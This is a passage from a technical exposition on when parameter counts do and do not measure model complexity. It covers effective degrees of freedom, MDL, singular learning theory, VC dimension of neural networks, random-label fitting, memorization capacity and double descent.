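The effects of searching and shrinking on the effective number of parameters can also cancel out. The lasso replaces the squares in the ridge penalty with absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. It therefore uses the data to select predictors, as best-subset search does. Yet under normal noise, with λ fixed in advance, its effective number of parameters equals the average number of nonzero coefficients. Tibshirani describes the increase from selection as exactly balanced by the decrease from shrinkage. Refitting the selected predictors by ordinary least squares removes the shrinkage,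 so the effective number of parameters then exceeds the average number of nonzero coefficients.

### Where effective parameters mislead

The effective number of parameters measures the average gap between training error and error on new data, which is not always a good measure of flexibility. Janson and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, each with a true value of 10,000 and a noise variance of 1. The model can fit only one outcome and must predict zero for the other, so least squares fits the larger one. This model is less flexible than one that can fit both outcomes, yet it has about 5,640 effective parameters, while the model that fits both has exactly two.

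A tiny change in the noise can reverse which outcome is larger, and both fitted values then jump by about 10,000, which makes the covariance enormous relative to σ². The gap itself is unimportant here because it adds only about 11,000 to a sum of squared errors of around 100 million, almost all of which arises because the model cannot fit the second outcome. Increasing the true values further raises the effective number without limit. Janson and colleagues prove that something similar can happen whenever least squares has to choose from a closed set of fitted values that is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted points can leave the set.

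They found a milder case in an ordinary-looking regression with 50 examples and 15 predictors. Several best subsets with fewer than 15 predictors had more than 15 effective parameters, although the model with all 15 predictors has exactly 15. They tried a few randomly generated data sets before finding one with a marked effect, so the example doesn't show how common the effect is.

Convex constraints prevent the effective number from exceeding the dimension of the constraint set, but tightening a constraint can still increase it. Kaufman and Rosset, in *When does more regularization imply fewer degrees of freedom?*, give examples in ridge regression and the lasso where this happens and the training error rises too. This doesn't contradict the ridge formula above, which holds λ fixed instead of limiting the size of the coefficients directly. Gelman (2023), in *Effective number of parameters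 in a statistical model*, still lists how to define the effective number as an open question, particularly for models with constraints, informative priors or several levels.

### Equal counts, unequal flexibility

Two laws from psychophysics, the study of how strongly people perceive physical stimuli, have two parameters each. For a stimulus of intensity x, Stevens's law gives a perceived strength of a·x^b, and Fechner's law gives a·ln(x + b). AIC and BIC therefore penalize both laws equally, but Jay Myung, Vijay Balasubramanian and Mark Pitt found in 2000 that Stevens's law is more flexible.

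The reason is the shapes of the curves. When a is positive, Fechner's curve always flattens as x increases. Stevens's curve flattens if b is between 0 and 1, is straight if b = 1, and steepens if b is above 1. If the responses at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 9, Stevens's law fits them exactly with a = 1 and b = 2, while the best Fechner curve gives about 0.6, 5.3 and 8.2. But at the same points, the Fechner curve ln(x + 1) gives 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, and the Stevens curve 0.70·x^0.63 comes within 0.02 of all three. With a little noise, Stevens's law could easily fit data generated by Fechner's law better than Fechner's law does.

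Minimum description length accounts for this difference with an additional term. For a regular model with a large sample, the description length is approximately

−ln L + (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln V.

V is an integral over the parameter values that is large when the model can produce many distinguishable distributions. For a model with one parameter and normal noise, the predictions trace a curve through the space of possible data as the parameter varies, and V is proportional to the curve's length. A long, winding curve passes close to many possible data sets, so the model can fit many of them. BIC leaves V out because V does not grow with n. This does little harm in very large samples when the candidates have different values of k, but when candidates have the same k and fit equally well, only the term in V separates them. In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*,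 Myung, Pitt and colleagues proposed description length to cognitive scientists for this kind of comparison.

Lucas (2017), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 7*, gives an example in which the model with fewer parameters is more flexible. Changing its one parameter only between 0 and 0.05 moves its predictions for four experimental conditions up and down between −1 and 1. The other model has two parameters, but it must make the same prediction for conditions 1 and 2, and likewise for 3 and 4. Lucas still says that counting parameters works reasonably well for many models.

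In 2017 the psychometricians Wes Bonifay and Li Cai measured such differences by fitting five models of test answers to 1,000 random data sets, drawn evenly from all the data the tests could have produced. Four of the models had the same number of parameters. Two of those four, an exploratory factor model and a bifactor model, tended to fit almost anything, while the other two fitted only particular patterns well. The fifth model, which assumed a single underlying ability, had one more parameter than the others, so a parameter count would have ranked it as the most complex, but it showed very little tendency to fit random data.

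People may also be sensitive to flexibility. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports preregistered experiments in which participants tended to prefer the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data. The participants' choices matched theories that average over all possible versions of an explanation, as the marginal likelihood does, instead of using only the best one.

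### Parameters that the data cannot identify

In the model y = abx plus noise, the data can determine only the product ab. If the true slope is zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, so the best parameter values form a cross instead of a single point. The argument for BIC then fails because it assumes that the likelihood has a single peak.

Suppose a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1 under the prior, and 10,000 examples are enough to distinguish slopes that differ by about 0.01. The prior probability that ab lies within 0.01 of zero is 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or 5.6%. If the model instead had two parameters that we could estimate separately from the data, the prior probability that both lie within 0.01 of zero would be only 0.01%. BIC with k = 2 assumes that the parameters can be estimated separately, so its penalty is much too high.

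Sumio Watanabe's theory of singular models replaces k/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. For large samples,

−ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ −ln L₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

where L₀ is the likelihood of the true distribution and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. In regular models λ = k/2 and m = 1. For the slope ab with a true value of zero, the share of the prior near the cross is (1 + ½ ln n)/√n. Taking the logarithm gives λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas BIC's count implies a coefficient of 1.

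Counting the slope once would correct most of this error. Drton and Plummer say that users of BIC usually do something like this, replacing the number of parameters with the model's dimension, the number of directions in which its distributions can vary. But they also describe models for which the dimension gives the wrong penalty. A mixture of two normal distributions with known variance has three parameters, the two means and the weight of the first component, and its dimension is also three. If the data come from two components, λ = 3/2, as BIC assumes. If they come from a single normal distribution, λ = 3/4, because there are many ways to make one component redundant. Its weight can be zero and its mean anything, or the two means can be equal and the weight anything.

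Drton and Plummer simulated 200 data sets of each size from 50 to 100 examples. For data from two components, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the true distribution, fell by 2.98 for each unit increase in ln n, close to the 3 that BIC predicts. For data from one component, it fell by 1.62, close to the 1.5 that Watanabe's theory predicts.

The error can be larger in reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outcomes at once through a small number of combinations of the inputs. With five outcomes, three inputs and three combinations, the usual formula has 24 parameters, but the model's dimension is 15. If the inputs have no effect, λ is 4.5, compared with 12 from the raw count and 7.5 from the dimension. This helps explain why BIC tends to select too few combinations in simulations.

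λ is hard to use in practice because it depends on the unknown true distribution. Using it to choose the number of mixture components would require already knowing that number. Drton and Plummer address this by averaging over the possible smaller models, weighted by how well the data support them, while Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion (2012)* shows how to estimate the penalty without knowing the true distribution. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have since found an algorithm that computes λ exactly for a broad range of models with two parameters. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

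With smooth, positive priors, λ never exceeds k/2, so BIC's count is either right or too high for the marginal likelihood. For maximum likelihood, a parameter count can be too low. When a normal mixture has one component too many and its means can lie anywhere, the log-likelihood of the best fit exceeds that of the true distribution by an amount of order ln ln n. This excess grows extremely slowly but without limit, so AIC's fixed penalty eventually becomes too low.

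### When to use the count

Scientists are debating how much they should prefer models with few parameters. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) cite the success of very complex models in protein folding and climate forecasting, and conclude that progress sometimes requires such models. They still see a role for simple models, which can be easier to interpret and require fewer resources.

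In the table, "too low" means that a penalty based on the count is lower than it should be.

| Situation | What the count gets wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fixed predictors, new outcomes at the same inputs | Nothing, on average | Correct |
| New inputs, with p close to n | Extra error between the old inputs | Too low |
| Few examples per parameter (AIC) | The large-sample approximation | Too low |
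| Predictors chosen by best-subset search | The cost of the search | Too low |
| Ridge regression with fixed λ | The effect of shrinkage | Too high |
| Lasso with fixed λ, counting nonzero coefficients | Nothing, on average | Correct |
| Same count, different formulas | The range of data each model can fit | Too low for the more flexible model, relative to the other |
| Non-identifiable parameters (BIC) | Many settings that give the same distribution | Too high |
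| Normal mixture with a surplus component and unrestricted means (AIC) | Growth of the maximum likelihood with n | Eventually too low |

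## Neural networks: weight counts, VC dimension and random labels

The VC dimension of a standard neural network rises with its number of weights, so replacing one measure with the other changes little. In this respect, neural networks are closer to linear classifiers, whose VC dimension equals their number of parameters, than to the sine rule or wide-margin boundaries, for which the two numbers differ greatly. Neither the weight count nor the VC dimension can explain why the same network predicts well after fitting true labels but no better than chance after fitting random ones.

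### VC dimension by type of unit

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. For two categories, the sign of the last unit's total gives the label. In the table, W is the number of weights, including the constants, and L is the number of layers. "Order" means constant factors are left out.

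| Activation function | Largest VC dimension for W weights and L layers |
|---|---|
| Threshold (0 or 1) | order W log W |
| ReLU (negative totals become 0) | between order WL log(W/L) and order WL log W |
| Sigmoid (a smooth step) | between order W² and order W⁴ |
| Sine | infinite, even for W = 1 |

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved the ReLU bounds in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017). They credit the threshold result to work by Thomas Cover, Eric Baum, David Haussler and Wolfgang Maass between 1968 and 1994. The sigmoid range comes from a 1999 textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett, as cited in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014). The last row is Vapnik's sine rule, a network with one sine unit and one weight.

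For ReLU networks of a fixed depth, h therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. Going from one million to two million weights multiplies the upper bound by about 2.1. Depth and the position of the weights also matter. In the upper bound, each weight counts once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so a weight near the input adds more than one near the output. If ten layers have equally many weights, the average weight counts 5.5 times. Two networks with the same W can thus differ in h, but W and h both depend only on the architecture, which is chosen before training.

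### Counting sign patterns

The upper bounds come from counting how many labellings a network can produce on m fixed inputs as its weights take all possible values. Because the inputs are fixed, the network's output on each one is a function of the weights alone, and a labelling is the pattern of signs of these m functions.

Suppose first that the network has only one weight and that its output on each of m inputs is a polynomial of degree d in that weight. Each polynomial has at most d roots, so together the m polynomials change sign at no more than md values of the weight. The number of labellings therefore grows at most in proportion to m, as it did for the sine rule with a bounded parameter, instead of doubling with each new input.

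For n weights, with n no larger than m, a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren's work in 1968 gives at most

2(2emd/n)^n sign patterns.

The lemma gives a loose upper bound. For lines in the plane, which have three parameters, it allows about 12 million patterns on 100 points, whereas the true number is 9,902. But 100 points have about 10³⁰ possible labellings, so even this bound proves that lines cannot produce most of them.

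Each unit in a ReLU network switches between passing on its total and returning zero, so the network's output is not a single polynomial in its weights. Bartlett and colleagues deal with the switches one layer at a time. The totals in the first layer are linear in the weights, so the lemma limits how many on-off patterns its units can have across the m inputs. Each pattern corresponds to a region of possible weights. Within a region, no first-layer unit switches on any of the inputs, so the totals in the second layer are polynomials of degree 2. Applying the lemma to these totals divides the region into smaller ones where no second-layer unit switches either. The same step is repeated for each hidden layer, and the degree rises by one each time. After the last hidden layer, the output on each input is a fixed polynomial within each region, and the lemma limits the number of sign patterns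 the outputs can have.

Multiplying the counts for all layers gives a number that grows like m raised to a fixed power. To shatter the m inputs, the network must produce 2^m labellings, which exceeds that number once m is large enough. The power is the sum, over the layers, of the number of weights in that layer and all earlier ones, so weights in early layers count repeatedly. In a threshold network, the first layer's outputs are fixed at 0 or 1 within a region, so the second layer's totals depend only on its own weights. Each weight therefore counts once, and the factor L disappears.

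This method fails for sine units because a sine has infinitely many roots. Sigmoids need a different way of counting, since they are not made of polynomial pieces.

The lower bound for ReLU networks comes from storing many labels in the digits of one number. A network stores n numbers of m bits each in its weights. Part of the input selects a number, the rest selects a bit, and the layers extract that bit as the label. The network can therefore produce any labelling of mn inputs. With m = 10 and n = 1,000, the simplest version of the construction has 53 layers and 1,322 weights and shatters 10,000 points.

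### A network whose bound is vacuous

Suppose we have 10,000 examples with 100 inputs each, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = w₁·max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

All n hidden units share the same 100 weights a, so the network has 2n + 100 weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that it can fit any outcomes on any n distinct inputs. We choose a so that a·x is different for every example, sort the examples by this value, and put b₁ below the first value, b₂ between the first and second, and so on. The second unit is then zero on the first example, the third is zero on the first two, and so on. We can therefore choose w₁ to fit the first outcome, then w₂ to fit the second without changing the output on the first example, and so on for the rest, just as each new polynomial term fitted one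 more of the ten coin tosses.

With n = 10,000, the network has 20,100 weights, about two per example, and h is at least 10,000. Putting h = 10,000 into Vapnik's bound with η = 0.05 allows a gap of 1.30 between training and test error, although no error rate can exceed 1. In a more common kind of network, each hidden unit has its own 100 input weights. That kind includes this network as a special case, so its h is at least as large.

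The bound becomes useless while the examples still far outnumber the weights. With 542 hidden units, the same construction has 1,184 weights, fewer than one for every eight examples, but its h exceeds 541, the limit for an informative bound.

Suppose a network for small colour images has 2,352 inputs (28 × 28 pixels in three colours), one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and one output, which makes 1,205,249 weights. The explicit upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives an h of at most 38.5 million. With that value of h, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 would take about 32 billion images.

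### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained several networks, including a version of that network with ten outputs instead of one, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained each architecture on the true labels, then again with every label replaced by a random one, without retuning the training settings.

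Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small groups of weights at many positions in an image. Zhang and colleagues used smaller versions of both. In the fully connected networks, every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. The table gives results for training without explicit regularization, that is, without any technique added to limit overfitting. Every network in the table had zero training error on the true labels. Random guessing gives an error of 90%.

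| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 18.0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

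The networks have between 24 and 35 weights per training image, so some setting of the weights could be expected to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues were surprised by how easily training found one. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images whose pixels had been shuffled differently in each image, and images made of pure random noise.

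When only some of the training labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. Fitting the random labels made predictions worse, but the networks still learned whatever pattern the remaining true labels contained.

The larger ImageNet data set, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, gave similar results. A full-size Inception network trained on random labels reached a training error of 4.8%. The same architecture trained on the true labels, without explicit regularization, had a test error of 40.2%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

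Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularization, rather than the size of the network, normally keeps overfitting in check by training networks with and without the usual techniques. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights as ridge regression does, changed the CIFAR-10 test errors by at most 1.6 percentage points. Adding randomly cropped copies of the images helped more, and with both techniques Inception's test error fell from 14.3% to 11.0%. On ImageNet, the full set of techniques lowered test error from 40.2% to 22.2%, but even the unregularized network did far better than guessing.

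These techniques did not generally stop networks from fitting noise either. The ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels when trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 was an exception and failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

### Why neither count can explain the difference

Inception's generalization gap was 0.14 on the true labels and 0.90 on the random ones. The architecture, number of weights, VC dimension, number of examples and training error were the same in both runs. An upper bound that depends only on these quantities is therefore the same for both. It must be at least 0.90 to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain the gap of 0.14 on the true ones. This argument applies to both parameter counts and the VC dimension, and it would still apply if someone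 found the exact VC dimension or the best possible bound of this type.

Shattering the training data requires fitting every possible set of labels, not just one random set, so Zhang and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the networks' capacity is "large enough to shatter the training data". The Sauer–Shelah lemma still lets us derive a lower bound on h from a single successful fit.

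If we call a prediction + when it is one of the first five categories and − otherwise, the random labels become 50,000 coin tosses, all of which Inception reproduced. If the network could produce fewer than 5% of the 2^50,000 possible labellings of these images, the chance of it reproducing the tosses would have been below 5%. We therefore assume that it can produce at least 5% of them. By the lemma, the number of labellings it can produce is at most the number of ways to pick h or fewer of the 50,000 images, which reaches 5% of 2^50,000 only when h is at least about 24,800. With that h and 50,000 examples, Vapnik's bound on the gap is 1.09, which is vacuous.

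Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so taking the inputs into account while ignoring the labels does not help. They add that Bartlett's 1998 bound, which uses the size of the weights instead of their number, does not apply to ReLU networks.

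Comparing architectures supports the same conclusion. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has only 5% more weights than Inception, but its test error is more than three times as high, even though both have zero training error. Most of the difference in test error must come from how well each architecture suits images.

### Test error as hidden units are added

Two years before the random-label experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues tested the usual advice about network size. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after reducing every image to 100 pixels. They increased the number of hidden units from one network to the next, used no explicit regularization, and trained each network to convergence.

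On MNIST, 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) were enough for zero training error on 50,000 images. Adding more units cannot improve the fit to the training data, but it increases the number of weights and the VC dimension. Test error still kept falling beyond 32 units, and it did not rise again even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens at about 455 units. If the number of weights or the VC dimension determined how much a network overfits, test error should have started to rise once training error reached zero.

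A larger network might have done better because it could represent the true pattern more accurately. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label in the data with its prediction, so that a network of that size could represent the pattern exactly. They then trained larger networks on 2,000 of these relabelled examples, and test error still fell as they added hidden units beyond the number needed for zero training error. It fell even when they changed 5% of the labels at random, which should have given the larger networks noise to overfit.

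They found nearly the same behaviour with a different optimization method, and weight decay improved the results only slightly. They suggest that training favours functions that are simple in some other sense, perhaps in having small weights. They stress that most weight settings that give a large network zero training error would overfit badly, so the result depends on which one training finds. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* uses these experiments as evidence against the textbook curve, in which test error first falls and then rises as a model grows. Later work found that test error can fall again after rising, a pattern called double descent.

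Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) add that two optimization methods can train the same network on the same data to zero training error and still give different test errors. A measure that assigns one number to the whole model class, as the VC dimension does, cannot account for this difference.

### In defence of the theory

These experiments are consistent with the theorem about VC dimension, which concerns what one can guarantee under every distribution, including images with random labels. Inception fitted those labels with zero training error but predicted new ones no better than guessing. The proof that a finite VC dimension is necessary relies on distributions of this kind, so a useful bound that covered them would have been false.

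According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the theory's practical advice is that a learning method must have a simple model class if it is to have a guarantee of good generalization. A method without this guarantee won't necessarily fail. A network can do well on photographs with their true labels without a guarantee that would also cover random labels, because the true labels are far from the worst case.

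The VC bound remains uninformative for these networks even if we count only the functions that training can reach. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that these may be only part of the full class, so the effective capacity may be lower. But the same training procedure also found functions that fit random labels, so the smaller class contains them too. Any bound for that class that ignores the labels must therefore still allow a gap of 0.90. A useful bound must depend on something that differs between training on the true labels and training on random ones, such as a property of the trained weights.

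The defence therefore works for the theorem but not for the broader claim that VC dimension determines whether a trained model overfits. Someone who accepts the defence can no longer cite a network's large VC dimension as a reason to expect overfitting on ordinary data.

### What a weight count does measure

The number of weights is a good guide to how much arbitrary information a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this for small GPT-style language models. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict a sequence better than chance only if it has stored something about it.

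A trained model gives each sequence a probability q, and a code based on the model needs −log₂ q bits to encode it. The number of memorized bits is 704 minus this length. For each model, Morris and colleagues added up the memorized bits over the whole data set and repeated the experiment with larger data sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity. Their models had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and they trained each for a million steps.

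Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equal to the information in 35,600 full sequences. The ratio ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter across widths and depths. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

Other researchers have measured storage with various kinds of data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier used facts about invented people. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the design of Morris and colleagues for whole networks and for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Basareh, Sanjay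 and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts of the form "Paris is the capital of France". Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random sequences of 100 binary digits.

| Study | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | about 2 |
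| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, six largest data sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary digits | 0.5 to 1 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about eight, so there is no universal number of bits per parameter. One reason they differ is training time. Tan and colleagues got estimates 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. Basareh and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits fell to 1 when the models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues showed their models some sequences far more often than others, and the 12-layer models saw the rarest only about 42 times, which may have lowered their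 estimate.

How much a parameter stores also depends on where it is in the network. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters each. An adapter attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, stored 2.0 bits per parameter, while one attached to the layers that process each position separately stored 3.1. A similar number of parameters trained as extra input to the network stored only 0.19 bits each.

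Basareh and colleagues dispute that storage is proportional to size. In their experiments, the number of facts a network could store grew exponentially with its width, far faster than its parameter count. That count excludes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each name the network can read and so grows with every new name. The network that stored their largest data set, 49,920 facts or about 700,000 bits, had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 in it. With all parameters included, storage levels off at about 2 bits per parameter, so their data also fit proportional growth for large data sets. The relationship between size and storage is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from how many facts they recall.

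In theory, a network can use more precise weights instead of more parameters, as in the constructions that hide many labels in the digits of a few weights. Trained networks seem to make little use of this precision. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, far below the limits of 16 and 32 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

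These rates help explain the random-label experiments. The random labels for CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, and Inception had 1.65 million weights, so it needed to store only 0.1 bits per weight. A model's storage capacity also limits how much of a large data set it can memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. If their rate holds at that size, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of the size of the text.

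A network with enough room to memorize its training data does not necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained small networks on half of all possible division problems modulo a prime p and tested them on the other half. For p = 113, memorizing the 6,328 training answers as if they were random would take about 43,300 bits, which by their estimate requires 55,000 parameters. Networks somewhat above this size solved the test problems as soon as they had fitted the training problems. Song and Ye had expected them to memorize the training answers first and learn the rule only later, a delay known as grokking. The delay appeared consistently only in larger networks, at roughly the size where memorizing random answers becomes faster than learning the rule.

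## Test error when parameters outnumber examples

In the textbook U-shaped curve, test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises once the model starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) followed the curve past the point where the model fits its training data exactly and found that test error fell again. They called the full curve double descent.

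### The double descent curve

Their clearest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a model that adds up N waves. The waves were random and fixed, so least squares fitted only their weights. When many sets of weights fit equally well, the method chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. As N grew, test error first followed the usual U-shaped curve, then peaked at N = 10,000, the smallest number of waves that allowed an exact fit. At that peak, the model could not classify new digits at all. With more waves, test error fell below the bottom of the U, and the limiting model with infinitely many waves did best.

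A neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve. The peak came near 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each image. This count applies to matching numerical targets exactly. Getting every label right can take far fewer parameters, as it did in the digit experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues. They saw no peak but may have missed one. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* notes that finding the peak can require training networks of many closely spaced sizes.

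Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that researchers had seen the effect decades earlier. Vallet and colleagues found it in simulations in 1989 by varying the number of examples instead of the number of parameters. Opper and colleagues derived it mathematically in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like the recent ones. Loog and colleagues add that some methods show no peak, including the linear support vector machine in Duin's experiments. Vapnik's digit results fit this, since test error fell as the number of weights passed the number of training images.

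### Least squares with more features than examples

Linear regression is simple enough to show where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n examples with p features each, all independent with mean zero and variance 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance 1. The signal strength r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients, and g = p/n is the number of parameters per example.

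If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm fit is the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent finds it without an explicit penalty on the size of the coefficients if they all start at zero, because each step adds a combination of training inputs and so never moves the coefficients in a direction that has no effect on the training predictions.

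Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess error of this fit, meaning its expected squared error on new examples beyond the unavoidable noise. It has two parts. The variance comes from noise in the training outcomes, and the squared bias is what would remain if we could average that noise away. For large n and p,

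variance = g/(1 − g) if g < 1, and 1/(g − 1) if g > 1

squared bias = 0 if g < 1, and r²(1 − 1/g) if g > 1.

With normally distributed features, the variance for finite samples is p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold, which agrees with the earlier formula for regression at new inputs. Above the threshold, it is n/(p − n − 1), the same expression with n and p swapped.

When the number of features p equals the number of training examples n, only one set of coefficients fits the training data exactly. Some combination of the features hardly varies across the training examples, so matching the noise along it takes very large coefficients, which cause large errors on a new example where that combination does vary. When p is much larger than n, the training inputs are long vectors almost at right angles to each other, so small coefficients are enough to match the noise.

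The bias arises because the minimum-norm coefficients always lie in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. On average, a randomly oriented n-dimensional space captures a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true coefficient vector, and the fit misses the rest.

The table uses r² = 5, so always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5. The last column is for ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

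| p/n | Variance | Squared bias | Excess error | Squared length of coefficients | Excess error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 | 14.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.45 | 10.45 | 14.55 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 0.61 | 4.59 |

Both the number of parameters and the VC dimension of the corresponding classifiers, which is p, increase down the table, so neither can explain why the error falls from 10.45 to 3.50. The standard classroom demonstration of overfitting fits a degree-9 polynomial to ten points. That polynomial has as many coefficients as examples, which is where the test error peaks.

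Adding training examples can also increase test error. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 lowers g, the ratio of features to examples, from 2 to 1.11 and raises the excess error from 3.5 to 9.5.

Above the threshold, extra parameters give the procedure more exact fits to choose from, so it can find one with a smaller norm. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with curves through ten points, built from random bent lines. The norm of the coefficients, scaled for their number, fell from about 695 with 40 bent lines to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 looks much smoother. They regard choosing the smoothest exact fit as a form of Occam's razor.

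But a small norm does not guarantee a low test error. Between p/n = 2 and p/n = 10, the squared length of the coefficients falls from 3.50 to 0.61, yet the excess error rises because the fit shrinks the real signal along with the noise. More generally, Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem connecting a small norm in a single fitted model to good generalization. Whether a preference for small norms helps depends on the problem.

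### Can the second descent beat the first?

In the table, the lowest excess error above the threshold is 3.47, at about 1.8 parameters per example, which is higher than the 1.00 for a model with half as many parameters as examples. Hastie and colleagues show that when the features have equal variances and the model is correct, the best ratio of parameters to examples is always below 1. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, every minimum-norm fit above the threshold is worse than predicting zero.

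But the table assumes that even the smallest model contains the entire signal. In practice, people add features hoping to capture more of it. Hastie and colleagues therefore also consider models that miss part of the signal, with the missing share shrinking as features are added. If that share is 1/(1 + g) and r² is again 5, no model with fewer features than examples beats predicting zero, which has an error of 5. The lowest error, 4.62, occurs at between five and six features per example, so the larger model has a real but small advantage.

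In their most favourable case, a few hidden variables determine the outcome and every feature is a noisy measurement of those variables. Each new feature helps average out the measurement noise, so the test error keeps falling as features are added beyond the threshold, and the largest model is the best.

The peak occurs largely because regularization is left out. With the best ridge penalty, the excess error in the table has no peak. Hastie and colleagues find that, for features of equal variance, this penalty gives lower error than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio. In the hidden-variable case, the best penalty goes to zero for very large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent therefore has little practical relevance. Practitioners normally regularize, if only by stopping training early, and studies of how language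 models improve with size generally show no peak.

It is less certain how far these results apply to neural networks. If training changes the weights of a very large network only slightly, the network behaves almost like a linear model with one feature for each weight. Hastie and colleagues use this similarity to motivate their calculation, but they caution that networks normally learn their features during training, which could change the results considerably.

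### When fitting noise does no harm

At p/n = 2, fitting the noise exactly adds 1.00 to the error, as much as the noise itself. When the features have unequal variance, this added error can be close to zero. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which this happens for the minimum-norm fit.

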